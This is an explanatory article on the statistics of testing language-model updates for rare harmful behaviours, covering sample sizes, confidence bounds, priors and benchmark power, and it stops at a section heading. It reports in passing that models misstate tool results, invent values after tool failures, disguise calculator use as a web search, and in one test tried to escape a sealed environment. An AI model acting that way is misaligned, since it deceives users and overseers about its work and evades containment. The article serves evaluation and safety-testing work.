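# Statistical power of sampling tests for rare behaviour changes between model versions

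## What a regression test for rare behaviour has to establish

A regression test compares a new version of software with the version it replaces to find out whether the change has broken anything. Developers of large language models need such tests because they update their models often, and an update that improves a model on average can still make it worse in some respect. A regression here means a harmful behaviour that the updated model shows more often than the version it replaces, including one that the old version never showed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which developers keep a frozen set of test cases and run it whenever the model version or the prompt templates change. They look for broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal or a new factual error, and don't require the new output to match the old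 word for word.

Sampling conversations easily finds frequent misbehaviour. If an updated model insulted one user in twenty, a hundred conversations would almost certainly show it. Behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand or once in a million conversations is harder to test for, because a test of ordinary size will usually contain no instance of it, whether or not the update made it worse. The statistics for such rare events are old and fairly simple, and most of the care goes into deciding what to count.

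### Why one prompt can pass a thousand times and then fail

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the software should always pick the most probable token. Above zero it makes a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts it, so the same prompt leads to different answers on different occasions. Even at temperature zero, answers from a shared server vary in practice. Thinking Machines traced this mainly to server load. The server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service, and batch size affects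 the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them.

For a given model, each prompt has some probability of producing a failure, meaning a sampled output that shows the behaviour under test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this the prompt's elicitation probability. If it is 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of seeing no failures in 1,000 samples.

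Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how common such prompts are. They put 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five small models trained to refuse, sampled 10,000 answers to each request, and had an automatic judge mark the answers. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most probable answer, but 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000 sampled answers. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate on single answers but reached 63.9% with 10,000, so the single-answer test missed a ten-point difference between the models. Some of these hits may be the judge's mistakes. Even if every answer were safe, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as having produced harm. The judge is probably more accurate than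 that, since the same procedure gave only 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, but the figures for very rare failures are the least reliable.

A test turns this randomness into a count. The developer draws a prompt at random from some collection, samples one answer, and has a grader (a person, a program or another model) decide whether the answer is a failure. After n such draws there are K failures. If the draws are independent, each has the same probability p of failing, and the chance of seeing exactly k failures follows the binomial distribution:

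P(K = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of n. For zero failures this shrinks to (1 − p)^n. The number p is the failure rate, an average over the prompts as well as over the random choice of tokens. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can arise because every prompt fails once in 10,000 attempts, or because one prompt in 10,000 fails every time. With a fresh prompt for each draw, the count behaves identically in both cases and cannot tell them apart.

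### False alarms, missed regressions, confidence and power

Because K is random, a test can give the wrong verdict in two ways. It can reject an acceptable update, which is a false alarm, or pass an unacceptable one, which is a missed regression.

Suppose a developer samples 10,000 conversations, holds back the update if any of them contains a failure, and regards a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 as too high. An update with that rate has a 37% chance of producing no failures and being released. An update with a rate of 1 in 100,000, which the developer would accept, has a 9.5% chance of producing at least one failure and being held back. Requiring two failures before holding back the update would reduce false alarms but let more bad updates through. With a fixed sample size, the developer can reduce one error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires more samples.

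Power is the probability that a test reaches the conclusion it was designed for when that conclusion is true. When the rule above is used to detect bad updates, its power is 63% against a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the developer instead uses it to show that an update is safe, power is the chance that a good update passes, which is 90.5% at a rate of 1 in 100,000. The error to keep small is then the 37% chance of passing a bad update. Statisticians usually want that error at 5% or less, so the rule is a poor way to show safety even though most good updates pass.

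The developer computes a 95% upper confidence bound from the sample, using a method that, over many repetitions, gives a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this particular model is safe, which would depend on what one believed about the model beforehand.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a study of automatic graders, gives a worked example of how these quantities determine the sample size. Suppose a grader reverses its verdict on 5% of items when rerun with nothing changed. Detecting a further 5 percentage points of reversals, with a 5% false-alarm probability and 80% power, takes about 185 items. Detecting a further 3 points takes 477. The formula divides by the square of the effect size, so smaller changes require many more items. Both examples involve behaviour that is already common. The formula relies on an approximation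 that breaks down when the expected number of failures is close to zero, as it usually is in tests for rare harms.

### Three meanings of a new behaviour

People who report that an updated model "newly exhibits" some behaviour may mean quite different things, and each needs different evidence.

A regression may mean that a behaviour's overall rate has gone up. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from OpenAI's products. The rate of "Lying About Tools", in which the model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result, was 65.0 per 100,000 assistant turns for GPT-5.2 and 206.8 for GPT-5.4. A change in what users were asking could have produced some of that rise. But the researchers also took conversations that users held with GPT-5.2, cut them off after a user's message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next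 reply. The rate in those replies was 198.2 per 100,000, which points to the model as the main cause.

Or they may mean that particular prompts which used to be safe now fail. This can happen with no change at all in the overall rate, as in these invented results for 1,000 prompts, each put once to both versions:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 965 | 15 | 980 |
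| Old version fails | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

Both versions fail on 2% of the 1,000 prompts, so comparing totals shows no difference. But the new version fails on 15 prompts that the old one handled safely, and a user who depends on one of those prompts is worse off. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls such a case a negative flip and defines the negative flip rate as the probability that the new version is wrong given that the old one was right. Here that is 15 out of 980, or 1.5%. The paper uses benchmark questions that have correct answers, but the definition also applies to safe and unsafe replies.

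A table like this one can also arise by chance. If all 1,000 prompts had the same 2% chance of failure under both versions, each version would fail about 20 times, and the two sets of failures would hardly overlap, even though the update had changed nothing. Separating real flips from noise takes several answers to each prompt. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, collected ten answers per item from pairs of small open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, while 11.0% of the items improved and 10.3% got worse. Comparing one answer per version missed 42% of the items that had changed by the ten-answer measure, and 25% of the items it flagged had not changed by that measure. The counts of changed items are probably too high, because a shift of two answers in ten counted as a change, and an item that both versions get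 right half the time will shift that much by chance in about half of all comparisons. Still, around 70% of the changed items moved by four answers or more, so it does seem that some items improved and others got worse while the average barely moved. This kind of evidence is much harder to get for rare failures, because a prompt that fails once in 10,000 attempts has to be sampled tens of thousands of times.

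The third possibility is a kind of failure that nobody had listed and for which no grader exists. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes one way to search for such failures. A language model reads typically 20 pairs of answers from the two versions and describes a difference it finds, and a blinded test then checks whether the difference holds in new answers. The method can find unexpected differences, but it doesn't guarantee that none were missed. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) acknowledges that its own version of the approach evaluates only the differences that the search discovers, and that these depend on the prompts.

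Williams and colleagues tried to estimate how common a new failure could be without their audit noticing it. Before inspecting their data, they assumed that the audit would notice any new kind of failure with at least ten instances in the sample, and that no more than ten new kinds existed. With about 700,000 conversations, this gave a detection threshold of 0.00286%, or roughly 1 in 35,000. At that rate, a behaviour would appear 20 times on average and fewer than ten times with a probability of about 0.5%, so the chance of missing at least one of ten such behaviours is at most 5%. This result depends mostly on the assumption that the audit never overlooks a behaviour with ten instances. The evidence for that assumption is one behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. The audit detected it in retrospect,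 and the researchers admit that it was fairly common.

### What to fix before sampling

A failure rate is meaningful only for a stated event, unit, set of prompts and way of running the model. If the developer chooses any of these after seeing the results, or lets any of them differ between the two versions, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the update.

A regression test needs a definition of the event that a grader can apply. False claims about tools, for example, can be defined in several ways. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) documents real conversations in which a model presented invented output as the result of running code, or falsely claimed to have visited a link. Only some users objected, so complaints are a poor substitute for grading. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, counted runs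 in which an agent reported a tool's result without having run any tool, and found rates between 0 and 42.5% depending on the model. Sethi and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied cases where the tool ran but returned something unusable, and the model either made up a value or declined with an invented excuse. Both behaviours could be called "lying about tools", but an answer that counts as a failure in one study is outside the scope of the other.

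A failure rate can be measured per response, per conversation or per agent run. If failures are independent and each response fails with probability 1 in 100,000, a conversation of ten responses fails with probability of about 1 in 10,000. Williams and colleagues graded only the final assistant turn, so reading their per-turn rates as rates per conversation would understate the problem. They also note that an agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls. If each call fails with probability 1 in a million, a run of 300 calls fails with probability of about 3 in 10,000.

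The choice of prompts can change a measured rate by a factor of a hundred or more. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed hateful content on 5.7% of the relevant prompts in that set, against 39.0 per 100,000 turns in ordinary use. Difficult prompts are good for finding failures, but they may even give the wrong direction of change. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, assistance with violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9% on the difficult prompts, while its rate in ordinary use fell by about a third. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sealed test environment in 1.5% of test runs. In those runs the task had no other solution, so the figure is little evidence of how often users would meet the behaviour.

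How the model is run includes the temperature, the available tools and the system prompt, the standing instruction a developer places before the user's messages. Sethi and Paturi found dishonest answers in 10.17% of cases under a neutral system prompt, 14.10% under one written to resemble real deployment, and 24.67% under the prompt that ships with CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents. A developer who tested the old version with the neutral prompt and the new version with CrewAI's could see the rate more than double even if the model had not changed. The surrounding software can also affect the rate. Gurram attributes much of the fabrication he measured to a program that accepted an action and a final answer in the same output, which ended the run before the action could happen.

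The developer also has to set a tolerable rate, meaning the failure rate at or above which it will not release the update. It has to decide what probability of a false alarm and what probability of a missed regression it will accept. It should record these choices, with a date, before anyone looks at the results, because one can always find a threshold that a finished test meets.

### Deriving a tolerable rate from exposure

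Whether a failure rate is low depends on exposure, the number of times the model will run once people use it, because the same rate produces more failures over more runs. If the model runs N times and fails at rate p, the expected number of failures is N × p. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to 1 − e^(−Np) for small p.

For a model with a million uses a day, this gives:

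| Failure rate | Expected failures per day | Chance of at least one in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the model produces one failure a day on average, but it produces two or three on some days and none on 37% of days. Angell and colleagues use the same example in a footnote and treat the expected number of failures as equal to the chance of at least one. The two are nearly equal when both are small, but here the expected number is 1 and the chance is 63%.

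Which column to use depends on how severe a failure would be. If each failure does limited damage that can be repaired, a developer can choose an acceptable number of cases per day and divide it by the number of daily uses. Accepting 100 cases in a million conversations, for example, gives a maximum failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the developer has to limit the chance of any failure at all, rather than the average number. At a million uses a day, keeping that chance below 5% requires a failure rate of about 1 in 20 million for one day, or about 1 in 7 billion for a whole year.

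Direct sampling before release cannot reliably detect behaviour this rare. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts the thousands of examples in a typical evaluation with the billions of queries a deployed model may handle in a day. Even the large OpenAI study has this limit. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 9.5%).

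### An example: false claims to have run a tool

In an invented example, a developer is about to update an assistant that can search the web, run code and open files. The failure being tested for is a conversation in which the assistant tells the user it has run a tool but the log contains no such call. The developer will release the update only if this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Graders have already checked 300,000 conversations from ordinary use of the old version and found no failures.

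The developer's immediate question is whether the new version's failure rate is low enough. Only conversations with the new version are relevant, and the formula for zero failures gives the number needed if none of them fails.

An update with a true rate of 1 in 50,000 would comfortably meet the release condition but could still be much worse than the old version. The old version's true rate may also be above zero, despite its clean record. If it made a false claim in 1 of every 300,000 conversations on average, a sample of that size would still have a 37% chance of containing none.

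The developer may also want to tell users that any increase is small. Finding no difference does not support that claim, because a test with few samples will find no difference between almost any two models. To support it, the developer has to set the largest acceptable increase, called the margin, before the test and then collect enough data to rule out an increase that large.

The test still does not cover behaviours that nobody has looked for. All 300,000 verdicts concern one event, a claimed tool call that does not appear in the log. Suppose the updated assistant stops inventing searches and instead opens the browser, does a sum in it, and presents the result as something it looked up. The log now contains a call, so the grader passes the conversation. This behaviour is calculator hacking, which Williams and colleagues measured at 35.2 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.4, or about 1 in 2,800.

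## How many samples bound the updated model's rate

The developer in the example needs to show that the updated assistant makes false claims about tools in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Suppose it samples n conversations with the new version and the graders find no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)^n. Once that chance is down to 5%, the developer can reject the rate p with 95% confidence:

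(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For p = 1/10,000 the answer is 29,956 conversations. The same sample also rules out every higher rate, because a clean sample becomes less likely as p rises.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean samples needed, 95% confidence | Clean samples needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
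| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 54% more samples, while ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the developer needs about 3/p samples. Conversely, n samples without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 300,000 conversations with the old version without a failure therefore bound its failure rate at about 1 in 100,000.

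Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that the rule comes from a one-sided bound. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n and the sample needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 to about 36,900. A developer who reports "95%" should therefore state which kind it used. They also warn against treating three as a limit on the number of failures in a later sample. The rule limits the average count in samples of the same size, and actual counts vary around that average. If the true rate is exactly 3/n, the next n conversations have a 35% chance of containing more than three failures.

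### The bound when some conversations fail

One failure ends the zero-failure test, but the sample still bounds the rate. The usual method is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. For k failures in n conversations, the upper bound p_U is the rate at which k failures or fewer would have only a 5% chance:

Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × p_U^j × (1 − p_U)^(n − j) = 0.05

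With k = 0 only one term remains, and the equation becomes the zero-failure formula. Statistical software solves it through the beta distribution, a family of curves over the values from 0 to 1. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies this form to the share of attacks that an automatic guardrail misses. At 95% confidence it reads

p_U = Beta⁻¹(0.95; k + 1, n − k)

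where Beta⁻¹(0.95; …) is the point with 95% of the curve's area below it. For large samples and rare failures the bound is about 4.7/n with one failure, 6.3/n with two, 7.8/n with three and 10.5/n with five. If the developer's first 29,956 conversations are clean and the next one fails, the bound jumps from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, show such jumps on a language model. They sampled answers to a single prompt and computed two-sided bounds at 99% confidence as the answers accumulated. They saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, where the bounds jumped as the harmful answers appeared. These bounds are on the probability of failure for that one prompt. The same equation bounds the failure rate across users' prompts only if the developer draws a fresh prompt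 from those prompts for each answer.

Nazeri and colleagues object that the lower bound stays at zero until a harmful answer turns up. They propose a program that searches for harmful answers and adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to them, which gives a minimum failure probability free of sampling error. Before a release, the developer needs to prove that a prompt fails rarely enough, but this minimum can only prove that it fails too often.

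### How often a good update passes

A sample large enough to establish the bound can still have a high chance of rejecting an acceptable update. Suppose the updated assistant's true failure rate is 1 in 50,000, one-fifth of the maximum the release condition allows. The chance that 29,956 conversations contain no failure is (1 − 1/50,000)^29,956, or about 55%, so the developer would hold back the update about 45% of the time.

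Allowing a few failures makes an update with a lower failure rate more likely to pass, if the sample grows to compensate. With two failures allowed, the developer needs about 63,000 conversations to limit an update that fails in 1 in 10,000 conversations to a 5% chance of passing. An update that fails in 1 in 50,000 then produces 1.26 failures on average and passes 87% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other failure limits, with sample sizes rounded up to the next ten. In every row, a pass rules out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher at 95% confidence.

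| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | Pass rate if true rate is 1 in 100,000 | Pass rate if 1 in 50,000 | Pass rate if 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,960 | 74% | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 47,440 | 92% | 75% | 31% |
| 2 | 62,960 | 97% | 87% | 39% |
| 3 | 77,540 | 99% | 93% | 46% |
| 5 | 105,130 | over 99% | 98% | 57% |

To choose a row, the developer needs two failure rates, the tolerable rate and a rate that a good update might realistically have. The developer also sets how often an update with each rate may or should pass, here at most 5% of the time for the tolerable rate. The developer starts with zero allowed failures, finds the smallest sample that meets the 5% limit, and calculates how often the good update would pass. If that is not often enough, the developer allows one more failure and repeats the calculation. For a good update with a failure rate of 1 in 50,000 and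 a desired pass rate of 80%, the search stops at two allowed failures.

Factory inspectors choose sampling plans in the same way, using a plot of the chance of accepting a batch against the share of defective items in it. This plot is called an operating characteristic (OC) curve. NIST's handbook page *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* uses a plan that inspects 52 items and accepts the batch if at most three are defective. By the binomial formula, this plan accepts 98% of batches in which 2% of the items are defective, and 22% of batches in which 10% are. A developer can draw such a curve for a model test before collecting any samples.

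The number of conversations needed rises steeply when a good update's failure rate is only slightly below the tolerable rate. For an update that fails 1 in 20,000 times to pass 80% of the time, the developer has to allow 12 failures in about 194,000 conversations. An update that fails 1 in 12,500 times would need about 1.4 million conversations. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control programs trained by trial and error, reports the same effect at much higher failure rates. About 45 runs without a failure rule out a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence, but the number of runs needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches 5%.

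The developer has to fix the allowed number of failures before sampling. If it plans for zero failures, finds one in the first 29,956 conversations, and then extends the sample to 47,437 in the hope of finding no more, an update with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Enlarging the sample while still allowing no failures doesn't help either. With 47,000 conversations, the first update's chance of passing falls to 0.9%, but the update with a rate of 1 in 50,000 passes only 39% of the time.

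The result with two failures and the result with none support the same bound, though releasing an assistant after seeing it fail twice may look worse. The developer can probably accept that if the failures are false claims about tools. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the developer would want to investigate any it found, even if the test allowed for some.

### What a prior adds

The developer needs a prior, not just a confidence bound, to state the probability that this particular update fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The prior describes how likely the developer thought each possible rate was before the test, and Bayes' rule combines it with the sample.

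A beta distribution with parameters a and b is a convenient prior. It acts roughly like an earlier sample of a + b conversations with a failures. After k failures in n new conversations, the updated distribution is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), all rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely. After a clean sample, the updated distribution has 95% of its probability below about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0 and 100%. A clean sample removes the weight near 100%, and the 95% point is about 1.9/n.

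After 29,956 clean conversations, a developer using the uniform prior can claim a 95% probability that the updated model's rate is below 1 in 10,000, provided it really did start out thinking that every rate was equally likely. With the Jeffreys prior, the same sample lowers the 95% upper bound to about 1 in 15,600, and about 19,200 clean conversations are enough for a bound of 1 in 10,000. But an update whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would produce 19,200 clean conversations 15% of the time, so the developer could report a 95% probability under its prior but not 95% confidence.

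*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) disputes both priors' reputation for neutrality when a sample contains no failures. The two priors give different answers, and priors with more weight at the extremes can push the 95% point arbitrarily close to zero. Each of the two priors also gives even odds that the failure rate exceeds 50%, which nobody would believe of an assistant about to be released to users.

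Winkler and colleagues prefer that people state their existing knowledge as a prior. In their example, an established contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. They use a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk is less than five times as high. Updating this prior with the 167 patients gives an average risk of 0.022% and a 95th percentile of 0.11%.

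A model developer might likewise centre its prior on the old version, but the test is supposed to find out whether the update changed the behaviour. If the developer counted the 300,000 old conversations as though they came from the new version, it would have a bound near 1 in 100,000 before sampling the new version. It could instead count each old conversation as a hundredth of a new one. That would give it the equivalent of 3,000 clean conversations, so with a uniform prior it would need about 27,000 new ones instead of 29,956. To choose the discount, the developer has to judge how much updates usually change the behaviour, which it can't do from the old version's record alone.

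The prior also gives an average rate, which suits some decisions better than an upper bound. After n clean conversations, the uniform prior gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next conversation fails, or about 1 in 30,000 in the example. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had recorded about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three as a cautious estimate of the test's false-alarm rate gave her a chance of under 2% of having the disorder, while using the average rate from an informed prior gave about 5%. The rule of three made the positive result easier to dismiss because it gave a higher false-alarm rate.

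### How far a clean result should shift belief

Bandana Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. In a preprint, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how strongly a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two possible failure rates, an unsafe rate p and a safer rate r × p, where r is between 0 and 1. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, so the safer model fails half as often. The likelihood ratio of a clean sample is

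Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − r × p)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. With 520 prompts, and rates of 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000, Λ₀ is 0.77, and someone who began at even odds would still give the higher rate a 43% chance. In the developer's test, Λ₀ is the chance that the bad update passes divided by the chance that the good one does. For 1 in 10,000 against 1 in 50,000, that is 5% divided by 55%, or 0.09, so a clean sample cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 11.

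The formula also gives the number of clean samples needed to multiply the odds by a target τ (below 1) or less, which is about −ln(τ) / (p × (1 − r)). Kaur sets τ = 1 / (L × O₀), where O₀ is the prior odds that the model is unsafe and releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay. With L = 100 and even prior odds, the target is 0.01. Reaching it with r = 0.5 takes 915 clean samples when the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

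Any budget therefore has a rate below which it can't buy the evidence. For at most N samples the limit is

p_min ≈ −ln(τ) / (N × (1 − r))

With 100,000 samples and a modest target of halving the odds, p_min is about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for harms rarer than this, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. The budget of 100,000 is an assumption, though. Williams and colleagues used about 700,000 conversations in their simulation of deployment, which would lower p_min to about 1 in 500,000. Asking for a tenfold cut in the odds instead of a halving would raise p_min for 100,000 samples to about 1 in 22,000.

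Kaur then compares a sheet with no failures to a sheet with one. The table shows how the preprint's results for 520 prompts change the odds that a model has the unsafe rate rather than half of it.

| Unsafe rate | After no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | odds divided by 13.7 | odds divided by 6.8 |
| 1 in 200 | odds divided by 3.7 | odds divided by 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | odds divided by 1.3 | odds multiplied by 1.5 |
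| 1 in 10,000 | odds divided by 1.03 | odds multiplied by 1.95 |

For rare harms, a test with no failures has almost no effect on the odds, while a single failure nearly doubles them. The two results are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of about ln(1/r) / (2 × n × (1 − r)), which is 1 in 750 for 520 prompts. Above that rate, a test with no failures is the stronger evidence, and Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing benchmarks altogether.

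The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Kaur acknowledges, a single failure also favours the safer model when the unsafe rate is above twice the crossing rate, or 1 in 375 here. At an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, the tester would expect five failures, so finding only one suggests a lower rate. The unsafe rate must be between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375 for a single failure to count against the model and for a test with no failures to outweigh it.

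This also means a failed test can be evidence in the update's favour. Suppose the developer allows no failures and finds one in 29,956 conversations. The update fails because the sample no longer rules out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But this result is about 2.2 times as likely at a rate of 1 in 50,000 as at 1 in 10,000. The sensible response is usually to run a larger test with new conversations and a new limit on failures.

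### What public benchmarks can certify

Kaur applied these calculations to eight public evaluation suites, ranging from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Kaur used the size of each suite and several assumed failure rates to calculate the probability that a model with each rate would finish the suite without a failure. Kaur calls this the probability of false certification. The audit did not involve running any models.

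AdvBench, a typical suite, contains 520 harmful requests. If a model fails on none of them, its failure rate is at most 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, at 95% confidence. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would show no failures on AdvBench 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would show none 95% of the time. The model that fails once in 1,000 would show no failures 73% of the time on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts and 12% of the time on the largest suite's 2,100. Seven of the eight suites are large enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, but none is large enough to rule out 1 in 1,000.

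The bounds depend only on suite size, so they don't measure the suites' quality. One of the eight, XSTest, measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and another, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions. Each bound applies only to a single model and to prompts like those in the suite. Detecting a difference between two models takes many more prompts.

A tester with a limited budget can learn more by choosing a procedure that separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. Kaur replaces the two failure rates with q₁, the chance that a procedure brings out the harm in an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. Suppose an expert's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. About 4,400 clean prompts would have the same effect if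 the failure rates were 1 in 1,000 for unsafe models and 1 in 2,000 for acceptable ones. If the campaign also succeeded against 90% of acceptable models, its failure would provide no evidence. These percentages are illustrative, and q₀ is hard to estimate because it requires models already known to be acceptable. A campaign of a hundred attempts also counts as only one trial, since each attempt builds on the last. A failed campaign also doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, and the developer's release condition is about that rate.

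### Whether the assumptions hold

Every sample size so far assumes independent draws and a grader that catches every failure. Kaur notes that benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates, so answers to related prompts tend to fail together, which makes a clean sample, one with no failures, more likely. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the developer's 29,956 conversations use only about 2,996 different prompts, ten times each, and that every prompt either always fails or never does. An update with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then produce a clean sample 74% of the time instead of 5%, and a clean sample would cut the odds by a factor of 1.3 instead of 11.

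Differences in failure rate between prompts don't always weaken the bound. If a tester gives the model each prompt on a fixed list once, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is at most what the formula predicts from the list's average failure rate. For example, if one prompt out of 520 always fails and the rest never do, the average is 1 in 520, but the test will always find a failure. The bound on the list's average therefore still holds. Extending it to users' prompts requires an argument that the list represents them.

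A more serious weakness in Kaur's measure of evidence is that it compares only two fixed failure rates, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000. The developer doesn't know that the update's true rate is either of these, and the strength of the evidence from the same 29,956 clean conversations depends on which rates are compared. With the unsafe rate at 1 in 10,000, they cut the odds that the update is unsafe by a factor of 4.5 if the safer rate is 1 in 20,000, by 11 if it is 1 in 50,000 and by 20 if it is zero. Changing the unsafe rate matters even more. At 1 in 1,000, a clean sample of that size would be practically impossible, so the test all but rules out a large regression but leaves some doubt about a small one. A prior spread over all plausible rates handles this better than any single pair, although the result then depends on the prior.

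The minimum certifiable rate is less sensitive to the choice of alternative. With 100,000 samples and a target of halving the odds, changing the alternative from half the unsafe model's rate to zero lowers the minimum only from 1 in 72,000 to 1 in 144,000. The minimum is much higher only when the two models fail at similar rates. For instance, it is about 1 in 14,000 if the safer model fails 90% as often as the unsafe one.

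## Testing whether the new version is worse than the old one

To find out whether an update has raised the failure rate, the developer has to compare samples from both versions, because a bound on the new version's rate doesn't show whether the rate has gone up. The comparison usually takes far more data than the bound.

### Sample sizes for two failure rates

Suppose the developer draws n conversations from each version, and the true failure rates are p_old and p_new. The difference between the two observed rates varies around the true difference with a standard deviation of

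√([p_old × (1 − p_old) + p_new × (1 − p_new)] / n)

The developer reports a rise if the observed difference is more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which happens about 5% of the time when the versions are equally good. For a real rise to cross that line 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.842 standard deviations above it. Solving for n gives

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p_old × (1 − p_old) + p_new × (1 − p_new)] / (p_new − p_old)²

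For a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the squared sum is 6.18, the bracket is almost exactly 3 in 10,000, and the squared difference is 1 in 100 million, so the developer needs about 185,000 conversations per version, or 370,000 in all. A clean sample of about 30,000 was enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. The comparison needs about twelve times as many conversations because both rates are uncertain and the difference between them is small.

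For any doubling of a rare failure rate, the formula reduces to about 18.5/p_old conversations per version. If the old rate is 1 in 10,000, detecting a 50% rise takes about 618,000 conversations per version, while detecting a tripling takes about 62,000. With 30,000 per version, the rate would have to more than quadruple for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

The same formula explains why public benchmarks are weak at comparing models. Kaur simulated comparisons between a model that fails on 1% of prompts and one that fails on 0.5%. A suite of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, detected the difference 22.6% of the time. Power was 14.9% for the smallest suite in the audit (250 prompts) and 59.3% for the largest (2,100 prompts). Reaching 80% power takes 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test, or 4,670 in a two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction.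 Kaur's example is an improvement, but detecting a regression from 0.5% to 1% takes just as many prompts. If the rates are a hundred times lower, rising from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, a one-sided test needs about 371,000 prompts per version.

### An exact test for a handful of failures

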